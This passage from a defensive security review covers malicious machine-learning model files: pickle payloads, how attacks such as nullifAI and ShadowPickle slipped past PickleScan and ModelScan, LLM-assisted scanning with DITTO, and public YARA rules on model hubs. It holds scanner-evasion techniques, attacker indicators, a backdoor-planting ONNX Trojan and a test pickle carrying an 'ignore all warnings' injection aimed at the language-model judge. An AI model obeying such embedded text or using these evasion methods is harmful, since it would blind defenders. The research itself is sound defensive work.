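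Download and control addresses rank third, and attackers can replace them even faster when they use a tunnel like the one in the Rapid7 case. They are worth collecting because they connect a file to other activity. HiddenLayer linked the Mythic pickle to its framework because Team Cymru, another security company, had already listed the address as a probable Mythic server. An organisation that doesn't use Cloudflare's temporary tunnels can block all of trycloudflare.com, a policy rule that still works when an attacker switches to a new tunnel address there.

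The file hash comes last because it misses near-copies. The two `rs_dnn_dict.pt` models reached VirusTotal less than six minutes apart with the same layers and nearly the same `data.pkl`, but their hashes differ. A hash is still the best way to check whether anyone in an organization downloaded a specific file, because a match needs no further analysis.

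## Model files built to escape scanners: nullifAI and the tests that followed

In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that had passed the hub's own security scans, and named the technique nullifAI. Loading either pickle file would have started a reverse shell, which connects out to the attacker and gives them a command line on the victim's machine. The attacker's address, 107.173.7[.]141, was hardcoded. Neither repository imitated a popular model to attract downloads, so ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method.

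The company published four SHA-1 hashes, two for each repository:

```
glockr1/ballr7
    1733506c584dd6801accf7f58dc92a4a1285db1f
    79601f536b1b351c695507bf37236139f42201b0
who-r-u0000/0000000000000000000000000000000000000
    0dcc38fc90eca38810805bb03b9f6bb44945bbc0
    85c898c5db096635a21a9e8b5be0a58648205b47
```

### Why PickleScan missed them

Hugging Face checks pickles with PickleScan, an open-source model scanner that JFrog's *Unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan* describes as the industry standard. PickleScan first has to find the pickle. It then reads the opcodes without running them and compares the imports with a denylist of dangerous functions.

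PyTorch packs its files as ZIP archives, but the nullifAI files were 7z archives. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. But `torch.load` can't open 7z archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the model some other way.

The pickles inside were also broken, and each one fails shortly after its payload runs. To test how PickleScan handles such files, ReversingLabs used a harmless pickle that writes a line of text to disk, and a copy damaged by one byte near the end. PickleScan warned about the intact pickle, but for the damaged copy it printed an error and reported no dangerous functions. Python also stopped with an error when it loaded the damaged copy, but only after writing the text to disk. PickleScan checked that the whole pickle was valid before looking for anything dangerous, whereas Python runs each opcode as it reads it.

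ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to also detect threats in broken pickles. The change seems to have helped. *SafePickle* later tested a newer version of PickleScan, 0.0.30, on five working malicious files, four of them from the ReversingLabs report, and it detected four of the five. ModelScan also detected four, Fickling one, and the antivirus program ClamAV none. A search for the files' hashes on VirusTotal found nothing either.

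The YARA rule from the previous section would also have missed the 7z archives, since compression hides the names it searches for. Once the pickle is unpacked, the damage near its end does not affect the rule, because YARA does not parse the file. A policy rule could catch the archive itself by flagging any file that has a PyTorch extension but starts with `37 7A BC AF`, the opening bytes of a 7z file. PyTorch cannot load 7z files, so there is little reason for a file with its extension to be in that format.

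### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

Researchers have kept finding files that a scanner and a loader interpret differently. According to GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), a flaw in how PickleScan and ModelScan parsed pickles let malicious files through both, and through Hugging Face's online scanners. ModelScan is a free scanner from Protect AI that McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, had picked out as a defence soon after the nullifAI news. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) describes a narrower mismatch involving an identifying number in some PyTorch files. PickleScan looked for the number among the opcodes, while PyTorch obtained it by loading a pickle, so the two could interpret the file's contents differently.

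*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on seven malicious files from earlier research, each packaged so that the machine-learning library would find the pickle but a scanner might not. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling failed to scan any of them.

The same group found a mismatch inside the pickle itself. A pickle can refer to an import by number, using a table that Python keeps in memory. Earlier instructions in the pickle can change that table, so a scanner that reads only the number can't identify the function Python will fetch. Qin and colleagues made two test files that do this. ModelScan scanned and passed both, and Fickling could not process either. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise the module that manages the table. It did not detect the eventual call to `os.system`.

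A scanner can avoid packaging mismatches by using the library's own loader to find the pickle and intercepting it before Python runs it. DITTO, built by Qin and colleagues, works this way. It scanned all 1,051 files in their test, while ModelScan scanned 833.

### Why a denylist is never complete

Even a scanner that reads every file correctly needs a list of dangerous imports, and PickleScan's record shows how hard it is to keep that list up to date. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* reported four ways to bypass the scanner, all fixed by version 0.0.23. In September 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025) described a gap caused by matching module names exactly, which let a closely related name through. In December, GitLab's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) reported that the list lacked `pty.spawn`, a function that starts another program. Version 1.0.3, from February 2026, still lacked whole modules,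 according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25456 · Pypi · Picklescan*. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) reports that versions before 1.0.1 missed indirect calls to `eval`.

The maintainers can fix each of these, but some Python packages exist to run commands, and the list would have to include all of them. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) found about 20 such packages with just a keyword search of the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue from which most people install Python software.

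The researchers then tested scanners on three malicious versions of each of 1,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face. One version imported from the PyPI packages. Another imported from a small module that the attacker supplies with the model and can name anything. PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 2,000 files in these two sets. A denylist might eventually include every risky package on PyPI, but it can't include every name an attacker could make up for a module.

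Both versions of the attack require the victim to install or download extra code and turn off PyTorch's default loading restrictions. Some legitimate models require the same steps, so these requirements alone would not necessarily deter people.

Making the list longer also causes more false alarms, because some functions are dangerous in one pickle and routine in another. `getattr` is the usual example. YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, uses it to retrieve part of the detection code while Python rebuilds the model. Qin and colleagues examined Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 recent pickle-based files and found 2,998 labelled "caution" and 21 labelled "unsafe". They inspected the 21 by hand and found them all harmless. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that use `getattr`. Users will probably learn to ignore a "caution" label that appears on a third of files.

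### An allowlist that trusts the wrong module

An allowlist blocks an invented name because the name isn't on it. PyTorch's default loader, which permits only a short list of imports, stopped all 2,000 of the files described above.

Pradhan and colleagues' remaining version got past PyTorch's allowlist by changing the code behind an approved name. The victim first installs a package that replaces a trusted part of Python, `collections.OrderedDict`, a container used in many PyTorch models. When the model then imports `OrderedDict`, PyTorch allows it because the name is on the allowlist, and Python runs the attacker's replacement.

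The table shows how many files each tool flagged or refused to load. Unlike the others, ModelTracer loads the model and monitors the resulting requests to the operating system.

| Tool | Unlisted package (of 1,000) | Attacker's own module (of 1,000) | Altered trusted module (of 1,000) | Harmless models (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
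| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's default loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The altered-module attack's headline evasion rate of 63% is an average over these five tools, and no single tool's rate is close to it. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every file, PyTorch's loader missed 96%, ModelTracer missed 18% and Fickling missed none. For someone who uses only one of these tools, its own row is more useful than the average.

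Two of the better results are weaker than they look. Fickling caught every malicious model because it flagged nearly every model, including 94% of the harmless ones. Trail of Bits had reported that Fickling's allowlist passed 99% of clean files. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different parts of Fickling, since Pradhan and colleagues called its general safety analysis and not the newer check designed for machine-learning files. PyTorch's loader caught 39 models only by accident, because of how the injected code fit with the end of those models. After a small adjustment, the loader caught none.

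*ShadowPickle* also reports that the attack evaded ten scanners and four model hubs. The ten scanners are the five above plus five that Hugging Face runs on uploads, which Pradhan and colleagues tested by uploading a few clearly labelled samples. None of Hugging Face's five flagged the basic altered-module sample, but Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, which combines a denylist with an allowlist, marked the other two kinds of sample as suspicious. Of the four hubs, only Hugging Face scanned the upload, so the hub result is evidence of evasion only there. OpenCSG has a scanner but did not scan the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

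Disguising the payload made it easier to detect. When Pradhan and colleagues used an obfuscation tool, the pickle had to import that tool's module. PyTorch's loader, ClamAV and Hugging Face's PickleScan all flagged this unfamiliar import, though none of them had flagged the undisguised altered-module sample.

A YARA rule for the import wouldn't work here, because it would match `OrderedDict` in many legitimate models. A rule could still match the command that the pickle passes to it, unless the attacker has encoded the command. But the better evidence is outside the model file, in the Python installation. Python's standard modules and third-party packages are normally in different folders, so Pradhan and colleagues modified PyTorch's loader to check whether a standard module came from the third-party folder, `site-packages`. The modified loader stopped all 3,000 malicious files and still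 refused only the same 54 harmless ones. They designed the check for this one attack, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect other ways to tamper with a module.

Defenders can turn the same check into a host rule that looks for new files in `site-packages` named after standard modules. The rule would raise some false alarms on old machines, where people installed packages such as `dataclasses` to add newer standard modules to older versions of Python.

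### A loading policy for each library

PyTorch's allowlist also blocks legitimate models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offer only pickles and found that 219 (15%) contained a model that the default loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries respond by switching the protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so whenever it loads one of its own models.

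PickleBall, the tool from Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate allowlist for each library. It analyzes the library's source code, starting from the class of model that the user expects to load, and identifies the other classes and functions that Python needs to rebuild a model of that class. The resulting policy has a list of names that the pickle may import and a shorter list of functions that it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle loader enforces the policy.

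Reading the source code can't reveal everything, because Python programs can attach new data to an object while they run. So if a model imports something the policy doesn't cover, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. The missing item is often left over from training, such as an optimiser setting, and isn't needed to run the model.

They tested it on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier research on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two themselves to evade scanners. PickleBall blocked all 84 and correctly loaded 201 of the harmless models, or 79.8%. PyTorch's default loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless models. (Qin and colleagues later inspected the malicious set and concluded that one of its files was in fact harmless.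 That hardly affects the result, but it does show how difficult these datasets are to label.)

YOLOv11 and YOLOv5 models account for 44 of the 51 refusals. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models from YOLOv11 and 4 of 12 from YOLOv5, but all 76 from `sentence_transformers`, the largest group. One cause is that YOLO models refer to the same code by different names, sometimes with the library's name in front and sometimes without, and the policy recognises only one form. A company that works with text embeddings might never have a model refused, but one that does object detection would probably have so many refused that it would stop using PickleBall.

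It takes some effort to set up. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, before the analysis would work. Someone also has to generate a new policy when a library changes. Computing time isn't an obstacle, since generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library and enforcing it added about 2% to loading time.

PickleBall assumes that the library it analyses is safe. *SafePickle* objects that a poisoned library would produce a poisoned policy, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude tampered libraries from their threat model. The altered-module attack is therefore outside that model, and nobody has published a test of PickleBall against it. Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their comparison because of the manual setup it requires. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might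 chain permitted functions to cause harm, though they knew of no such attack.

### Classifying files by structure

*SafePickle* uses how often each opcode occurs in a pickle, rather than lists of names, to detect malicious files. It converts the opcode counts to percentages and trains a standard machine-learning classifier on them to separate malicious files from harmless ones. The method takes under a millisecond per file, and nobody has to write a policy for each library. It also handles compressed and nested files that the conventional scanners could not open.

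The best version, a random forest, caught 87.5% of malicious files and passed 96.9% of harmless ones in a test on files from the paper's own collection. The published F1 score of 90% overstates the classifier's lead over rival scanners. With 79 malicious and 648 harmless files in the collection, those two rates give an F1 score of about 82% for detecting malicious files. The 90% matches the average of that score and the corresponding score for harmless files, whereas the rival scanners' scores cover malicious files only. The classifier still beats Fickling, the best of those scanners in the test, which scored 63%.

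The classifier did much worse on files from outside its own collection. When *SafePickle* trained it on that collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, which uses a denylist, caught 97% and passed 93% of the same files. The abstract mentions only that the classifier beat PickleBall on this test, with an F1 score of 81% to PickleBall's 76%. The paper's results table shows that PickleScan scored higher than both, at 87%.

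This kind of drop is common when a classifier is run on data unlike its training set, and defenders can expect it because every company has its own mixture of models. Retraining on local files would probably help, but that requires labelled malicious files. The paper also leaves open whether an attacker could pad a pickle with harmless opcodes until its percentages look normal. The dataset is public but the code is proprietary, so outsiders would have to rebuild the classifier to test this.

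### Asking what an import is for

DITTO tries to solve the `getattr` problem by looking at how a pickle uses each function. It steps through the opcodes without executing anything risky and records what each step would do. It then removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which assesses whether they are consistent with rebuilding a model. For example, it is normal for `getattr` to fetch part of a YOLO detector, but not for `eval` to receive code unrelated to the model's structure.

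The full record of a pickle averages about 255,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Trimming reduces the average to about 28,000, which lowers cost and improves accuracy. Without trimming, false alarms rose from 7 to 50.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, running it three times because language models don't always give the same answer. It caught all 92 malicious files in every run and raised an average of seven false alarms per run, a rate of 0.7%. Its F1 score was 0.966, compared with 0.776 for ModelScan, the best of the other scanners.

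The result depends heavily on which language model makes the decision. Qin and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, because that model treated demonstration attacks that only printed a message as harmless. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. A company that switched models to save money could therefore change what its scanner detects, even if the scanner's code stayed the same. In seven of the default model's 20 false alarms over the three runs, the written reasoning described a harmless file but the verdict was "likely malicious".

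An attacker can also include text meant to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tested one pickle containing an instruction to ignore all warnings, and DITTO still flagged it. One test is weak evidence, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

DITTO takes 4.2 seconds to scan a file, while PickleScan takes 0.2 seconds. Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 pickle-based files in popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026. Scanning them one after another would take DITTO about 11 hours and PickleScan about half an hour. Even the longer time is manageable for a hub, and a company that approves a few models a week would spend a trivial amount of time scanning with either tool.

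### The same scanner, very different scores

Most of these authors tested their own tool or their own attack on a dataset they had built themselves. Several tested the same scanners, so comparing their results shows how much this matters. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmless files the tool flagged or refused, and the second is the share of malicious files it missed.

| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | *SafePickle*, own files | Pradhan and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
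|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | – | 100% / 2.5% | 0% / 100% | 28.7% / 0% |
| ModelScan | 6.3% / 10.7% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 4.9% / 8.4% |
| Fickling | – | 14.3% / 42.9% | 94.5% / 0% | 99.5% / 1.2% |
| PyTorch's default loader | 37.7% / 0% | – | 1.8% / 32.0% | – |
| ModelTracer | 0% / 47.6% | – | 0% / 10.6% | – |
| PickleBall | 20.2% / 0% | – | – | – |
| SafePickle | – | 3.1% / 12.5% | – | – |
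| DITTO | – | – | – | 0.7% / 0% |

PickleScan flagged every harmless file in one test and none in another, partly because of how the files were chosen. Pradhan and colleagues used harmless models that had not been flagged by Hugging Face's scanners, which include PickleScan, so it was almost bound to raise no false alarms. Qin and colleagues did roughly the opposite. They included the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and PickleScan flagged all 21 again. PyTorch's loader likewise did well on Pradhan's text-generation models, which mostly need only standard PyTorch functions, but badly on Kellas's collection, a quarter of which was YOLO models.

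Some of the differences must come from how the results were measured. *SafePickle* also ran ModelScan on PickleBall's dataset and reported that it flagged 100% of the harmless files, whereas Kellas and colleagues had found 6.3%. The scanner cannot have changed that much. *SafePickle* counted a file as malicious if ModelScan's output listed any issue, and the most likely explanation is an error in reading that output.

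Miss rates vary just as much, because they depend on the attacks in the test. PickleScan and ModelScan do well on ordinary malware from Hugging Face, much of which calls `exec` or `system`. ModelTracer does worse, partly because it ignores payloads that only read or write files. The 100% miss rates come from attacks that researchers designed to evade those scanners. Hubs now receive mainly ordinary malware, so PickleScan is more useful than Pradhan's results suggest. Those results better indicate what would happen if attackers started trying to evade it.

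### Using a scanner as an admission gate

Many companies copy approved models into an internal registry and let staff download only from there. Nice tested whether static scanners, which inspect a file without loading it, are reliable enough to decide which models enter such a registry. This is the closest to a neutral test, since Nice proposed no new scanner. Some of the scanners had blind spots in particular formats, so a company that tested its scanner only on ordinary PyTorch files could overestimate its protection.

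The gate also has to handle scanner failures, such as PickleScan's on the damaged pickles. If it counts an error as a pass, an attacker only needs to make the scanner crash. Rejecting every file that causes an error closes this gap and would have stopped the seven repackaged files in Qin's test, but it can also block many harmless files. ModelScan failed to scan 218 of the 1,051 files in that test, and the published error rates imply that about 209 of these were harmless. PickleScan failed on only 18, so the strict policy is much more practical with PickleScan.

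Running several scanners and rejecting any file that one of them flags catches more malicious files, but it also raises more false alarms. If Fickling's general analysis were included, nearly every model would need a manual review. In one manual review, Kellas and colleagues had to go through a pickle's operations and then check them against the Flair library's source code to clear a Flair model that Hugging Face had marked as suspicious.

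### Formats without code

The other option is to stop accepting pickles. SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only the weights. It is less convenient because users need the code for the model's architecture separately, and someone has to convert old models, which does not always go smoothly.

Model publishers are moving away from pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes years of older models, but they suggest that people publishing new models mostly choose other formats.

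The older pickle format is still in heavy use. Kellas and colleagues counted more than 400 million downloads a month from repositories with only pickles, and another 1.7 billion from repositories with both pickle and SafeTensors versions. People who convert a model often leave the pickle in place for users with older software. Fine-tuned versions of recent language models sometimes come with a small pickle that records the training settings, even though the weights are in a safe format. A company that has chosen SafeTensors therefore still needs a rule that blocks pickle files, including those in an approved model's repository.

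## Public YARA rules: how they are shared and what they find on model hubs

Writing and testing a YARA rule takes time, so many defenders start with rules others have published. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues studied where these rules come from and how well they work. They downloaded the 1,853 repositories that GitHub labelled as YARA code on 27 July 2025, with their full histories, and extracted 8.4 million rules.

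Nearly all of these were copies. The researchers used fuzzy hashing, which gives similar texts similar hashes, to find copies that differ only in spacing, names or comments. They grouped rules that scored at least 65 out of 100 for similarity, which left about 94,400 distinct rules. This method had an F1 score of 77% on a test set of altered rules and deliberately misleading lookalikes, so the total is approximate.

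The paper also gives the share of duplicated content as 89%, which doesn't fit its own totals. Only 94,400 of the 8.4 million rules are distinct, so almost 99% are copies. Each distinct rule appears 89 times on average, so the 89% may be that number mistakenly written as a percentage.

### Old copies and few authors

Ten people, about 1.3% of the identified authors, account for 80% of adoption, measured by how often their rules appear across repositories. The researchers credited each rule to whoever first committed it on GitHub, so someone who uploaded rules from a security company's report would count as the author of those rules. Of the distinct rules, 26.8% appear in only one repository.

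People share YARA rules by copying the text, which leaves no link to the original. If the author later fixes a false alarm, the copies still raise it. A Python project, by contrast, can declare a dependency on a package and fetch its next version.

The median time between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in a repository that copies it was 1,525 days, or 4.2 years. ReversingLabs' own collection had no lag, while ContainSAGES, a repository with more than 2.4 million rules, averaged 3,021 days. The lag measures how old a rule is when someone copies it, so a repository created in 2025 and filled with rules from 2015 has a lag of ten years even if its owner copied everything on the first day. An old rule may also still match old malware. Only 30.7% of the repositories had changed in the previous year, which is a clearer sign of neglect.

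The first rule for a new threat can appear within days or take years. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues studied 14 malware families and found that the first rule for the WannaCry ransomware appeared on the day it was disclosed, and the first for the Sunburst backdoor within two days. The first rule for QakBot, which began as a banking trojan, took 4,589 days, or more than 12 years. The researchers dated rules by commit messages and file names that mention the family, so they could have missed earlier rules in general-purpose files. Even so, publicity seems to matter a lot, and malicious model files have had much less of it than WannaCry.

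### Good syntax and many false alarms

The researchers then tested the 14,595 rules that appear in at least three repositories. They first ran yaraQA, a checker that starts each rule at 100 and deducts points for problems such as missing descriptions, inefficient patterns or conditions that can never be true. The average score was 99.45.

Next they ran the rules on real files. The harmless files came from fresh Windows installations and popular programs on download sites. The malware came from the public collection theZoo and from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attacks. The paper's abstract gives 4,026 malicious and 2,000 harmless files, but its introduction gives a total of 1,910 files, and nothing in the paper explains the difference.

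A rule called `contentis_base64` raised 1,337 false alarms, which is two thirds of the harmless files if there were 2,000. It is supposed to find base64-encoded data, but it accepts any unbroken run of twelve letters or digits, so the word "architecture" triggers it. Another rule flagged 372 harmless files because they import a standard Windows function for reporting errors. yaraQA can't catch such problems because it checks how a rule is written and has no data on how common the rule's strings are.

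Slower rules were not more accurate. `contentis_base64` took 45.7 seconds in the speed test. `SierraBravo_Two`, which looks for specific byte sequences at specific positions in a program, took 17.5 seconds and raised no false alarms.

The paper also criticises public rules for low recall, but this is less convincing because the researchers appear to have measured each rule against the whole malware collection. A rule written for one family should miss all the others. A fair test would need malware labelled by family.

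The main limitation for AI infrastructure is that the harmless files included no models, so the study can't show how the rules behave on gigabytes of weights or on the Python code that comes with some models.

### What the rules matched on five hubs

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues ran public rules on material from five model hubs for *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026). They studied models that come with their own Python code, which a loading library runs if the user sets an option such as `trust_remote_code`. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories had such code.

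Of 70 public rule sources, only 25 had rules that could be compiled, 7,657 in total, because the others were too old for the version of YARA used. This result and the near-perfect syntax scores can both be true, because those scores cover only widely copied rules, and a single faulty rule stops YARA from compiling the whole file that contains it.

| Hub | Repositories analysed | Repositories with a match | Most frequent rule | Share of matches |
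|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,562 (6.98%) | JT 3D file format | 82.54% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 24 (0.39%) | JT 3D file format | 60.55% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 200 (6.26%) | JT 3D file format | 86.28% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 12 (75%) | "Suspicious signature" | 35.51% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 3 (11.5%) | Three virtual machine rules, tied | 23.08% each |

JT is a format for 3D engineering models, developed by Siemens, and a match for it is not evidence of an attack. The next most frequent rules on Hugging Face detect references to the virtual machine programs VirtualBox and QEMU, with 1,260 matches each. Some malware checks for a virtual machine to avoid analysis, but a lot of ordinary software also refers to these programs. The two rules also have the same count as each other on ModelScope and on PyTorch Hub, which suggests that they mostly matched the same files.

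A rule's share of matches is a poor measure of how many repositories it affects. On OpenCSG, the JT rule matched 4,554 times in at most 24 repositories, an average of about 190 or more matches per repository.

Siddiq and colleagues interpret the matches as signs of file types and environment checks, not as clear evidence of malware. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they describe most of the "malicious code" as checks for virtual machines, although they do not report confirming that any of it was malicious. They also ran dedicated model scanners, which found nothing in the code but mainly inspect model files.

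The JT matches probably came from source code rather than model weights. Before the security tests, the researchers had narrowed their material to 67,009 Python files that could run while a model loads.

One possible cause is that the rule searches for too little. According to The National Archives, a real JT file begins with the word "Version", followed five or six bytes later by "JT". A rule that searched anywhere in a file for "Version" alone would match the notice "Apache License, Version 2.0" at the top of much open-source Python code. This is a guess, since Siddiq and colleagues do not print the rule. It also doesn't explain why only 7% of the repositories matched, since the notice is common enough that more should have.

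Some public rules match bytes regardless of their position. Ecosyste.ms' *yara-forensics* describes a collection with two sets of file-type rules. One matches the identifying bytes only at the start of a file, while the other searches for them anywhere in a disk image. The second set can find photographs inside the image, but on ordinary files it will match anything that contains the bytes. Someone who downloads every public rule will get file-type rules along with the malware rules, and should remove the file-type rules before using the rest for alerts.

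### Chance matches in weight files

Running the same rules on the weights themselves would produce the kind of accidental matches already described for `exec`. By default, YARA matches a string anywhere in a file, so the risk of an accidental match depends on the string's length and the file's size.

In random data, a string of *k* exact bytes has a chance of 1 in 256^*k* of appearing at any given position. A file of *N* bytes should therefore contain about *N*/256^*k* accidental matches, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*N*/256^*k*). A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, which gives these results:

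| Exact bytes in the string | Expected accidental matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | Practically 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 0.00006 | 0.006% |
| 8 | 0.000000001 | About 1 in a billion |

A five-byte string has a 1.4% chance of matching this model by accident. If a collection has 100 rules that each need just one such string, the chance that at least one of them fires is 77%. The `nocase` modifier raises the chance for a single string to 37%, because five letters can be written in 32 combinations of upper and lower case.

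Flexible patterns can be much weaker than their length suggests. `contentis_base64` requires twelve characters in a row, but each can be any of about 64 characters, a quarter of all byte values. In random data, the chance of a match at each position is (1/4)^12, the same as for a string of three fixed bytes. The rule would find roughly 950 matches in a random file of this size.

Real weights are not random. In the usual 16-bit formats, every second byte holds most or all of the exponent. As in 32-bit weights, that byte is hardly ever a letter, so words almost never form.

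Byte patterns that resemble weights match more often than the table suggests. Suppose a four-byte pattern has typical exponent bytes in the right two places, and each of those bytes occurs in one weight out of eight. The chance of a match at each pair of neighbouring weights is 1/8 × 1/256 × 1/8 × 1/256, or about 1 in 4.2 million. Across 8 billion pairs, the pattern would match about 1,900 times instead of four. The table is a better guide for compressed files and for models that store each weight in about four bits, because their bytes are closer to random.

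The best way to reduce chance matches is to fix the string's position. A four-byte string required at the start of the file can match at only one position instead of 16 billion. Requiring two independent five-byte strings instead of one lowers the probability of a chance match from 1.4% to 0.02%. For PyTorch archives, extracting `data.pkl` and scanning only that file is simpler.

### False alarms on a hub of two million models

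Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many malicious models there are to find, and nobody knows that number for Hugging Face. As a starting point, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a check of 10,000 Hugging Face models that a classifier had judged harmless. The researchers examined them with the language model GPT-5.5 and confirmed a payload in one. That payload, probably a test, ran `touch`, a command that creates an empty file or updates a timestamp.

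One case in 10,000 would mean 200 malicious models on a hub of two million, but with only one case, the plausible range is about 5 to 1,100. Siddiq and colleagues cite another project, MalHug, which found 91 malicious models, so 200 is at least a reasonable order of magnitude.

Suppose a rule set catches 180 of the 200:

| Harmless models flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
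|---|---|---|
| 7% | 139,986 | 0.13% (1 in 780) |
| 1% | 19,998 | 0.9% (1 in 110) |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 8% (1 in 12) |
| 0.01% | 200 | 47% (about 1 in 2) |

The first row uses roughly the rate at which public rules matched Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and assumes that models in general would match as often. At five minutes per alert, one reviewer would need about 11,700 hours to check them all, or more than six years of full-time work. For at least half the alerts to be correct, the rules could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless models.

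That level is hard to reach with a large collection because the false alarms of individual rules add up. If each of 7,657 rules independently flagged one harmless model in a million, the whole set would flag about 15,000 of the two million.

A company has a much easier task than a hub. If it approves 50 models a month using rules with a 7% false alarm rate, it can expect three or four false alarms. That is manageable as long as the reviewer keeps taking each alarm seriously.

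### An attack that no public rule covers

Even after removing every noisy rule, a defender can miss an attack that nobody has written a rule for. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a Trojan that poses as an extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models. Extensions normally make models run faster, but this one reads and changes the numbers inside a model during training, and can plant a backdoor or leak the training settings.

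The researchers scanned the Trojan with 12,549 public YARA rules. Of these, 7,475 came from eight collections and 5,074 from the core package of YARA Forge, a curated set of public rules. The only matches were for general features that plenty of harmless software also has, such as base64 packing and traces of PyInstaller, a tool that bundles Python programs. The antivirus program ClamAV, with 3.6 million signatures, found nothing.

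The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, listing YARA among five scanners that raised no flags. YARA did produce matches, but an analyst could not have told from them that the file was malicious.

This is weak evidence about what YARA can detect. The Trojan was a new research prototype, so rules for known malware would not be expected to match it. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point and call the result a test of a coverage gap. An analyst with a sample could probably write a rule for that build, but a rule for the whole type of attack would be much harder to write because legitimate extensions register through the same interface and perform many of the same operations. The Trojan also avoids starting programs or opening network connections, so a behavioural rule that detects a model server starting a shell would miss it.

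A list of approved extensions is more promising. Rahaman and colleagues recommend checking which extensions are loaded and disabling unused interfaces. An alert for any extension outside the list would work even on a Trojan no analyst had seen before, but it wouldn't detect tampering with an approved extension.

### Choosing and testing shared rules

When Florian Roth introduced YARA Forge, his curated collection of rules, in 2023, he said people often make the mistake of gathering rules from as many repositories as they can, only to find that quality and false alarms vary enormously. A curated set is a better starting point because it gives a small team far fewer bad rules to find and remove, though it can't cover threats that nobody has written rules for, as the (A)iSpy result shows.

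Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues advise getting each public rule from its original repository and treating it as outdated until tests show otherwise. Keeping rules under version control records who changed each one and why, and lets users merge the author's later fixes. Network rules more often come from maintained collections with revision numbers, and indicators come as dated lists. The *YARA Style Guide* asks for a description of 60 to 400 characters that preferably starts with "Detects". Anyone who reads these descriptions before loading a collection will probably notice a rule that detects 3D files.

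Every change should also trigger automatic tests. The simplest test compiles the rules with the version of YARA that will run them, which would have exposed the 45 unusable sources in Siddiq's list. The next scans harmless model files, which should include 16-bit and 4-bit weights, PyTorch archives, old pickles, YOLO models that import `getattr`, tokenizer vocabularies and Python files with licence notices.

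The test set needs to be larger than most people would expect. If a rule raises no false alarms on *n* representative files, we can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. After a clean result on 2,000 files, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 3,000 false alarms on a hub of two million models. Showing that a rule flags fewer than one harmless model in 11,000 takes about 33,000 files. For the company that approves 50 models a month, a clean result on 300 files would be enough to expect at most one false alarm every two months.

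A rule also needs a test file that it should match. Real malware would work, but it must be kept in an isolated environment with controlled access, and many organisations don't want it in their automated tests. *Aray* (Valente, Júnior and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds a harmless substitute from the rule itself.

Aray takes the first public rule in a file and works out one set of bytes that would satisfy it. For a rule that requires "alpha" at position 0x600 and "beta" at 0x800, it writes a small Linux program with those strings at those positions. If a rule contains alternatives, wildcards or regular expressions, a language model can propose a narrower version, such as one that keeps only one side of an `or`. Ordinary code then checks the proposal, lists the required strings and numbers, decides where to place them and writes the output file.

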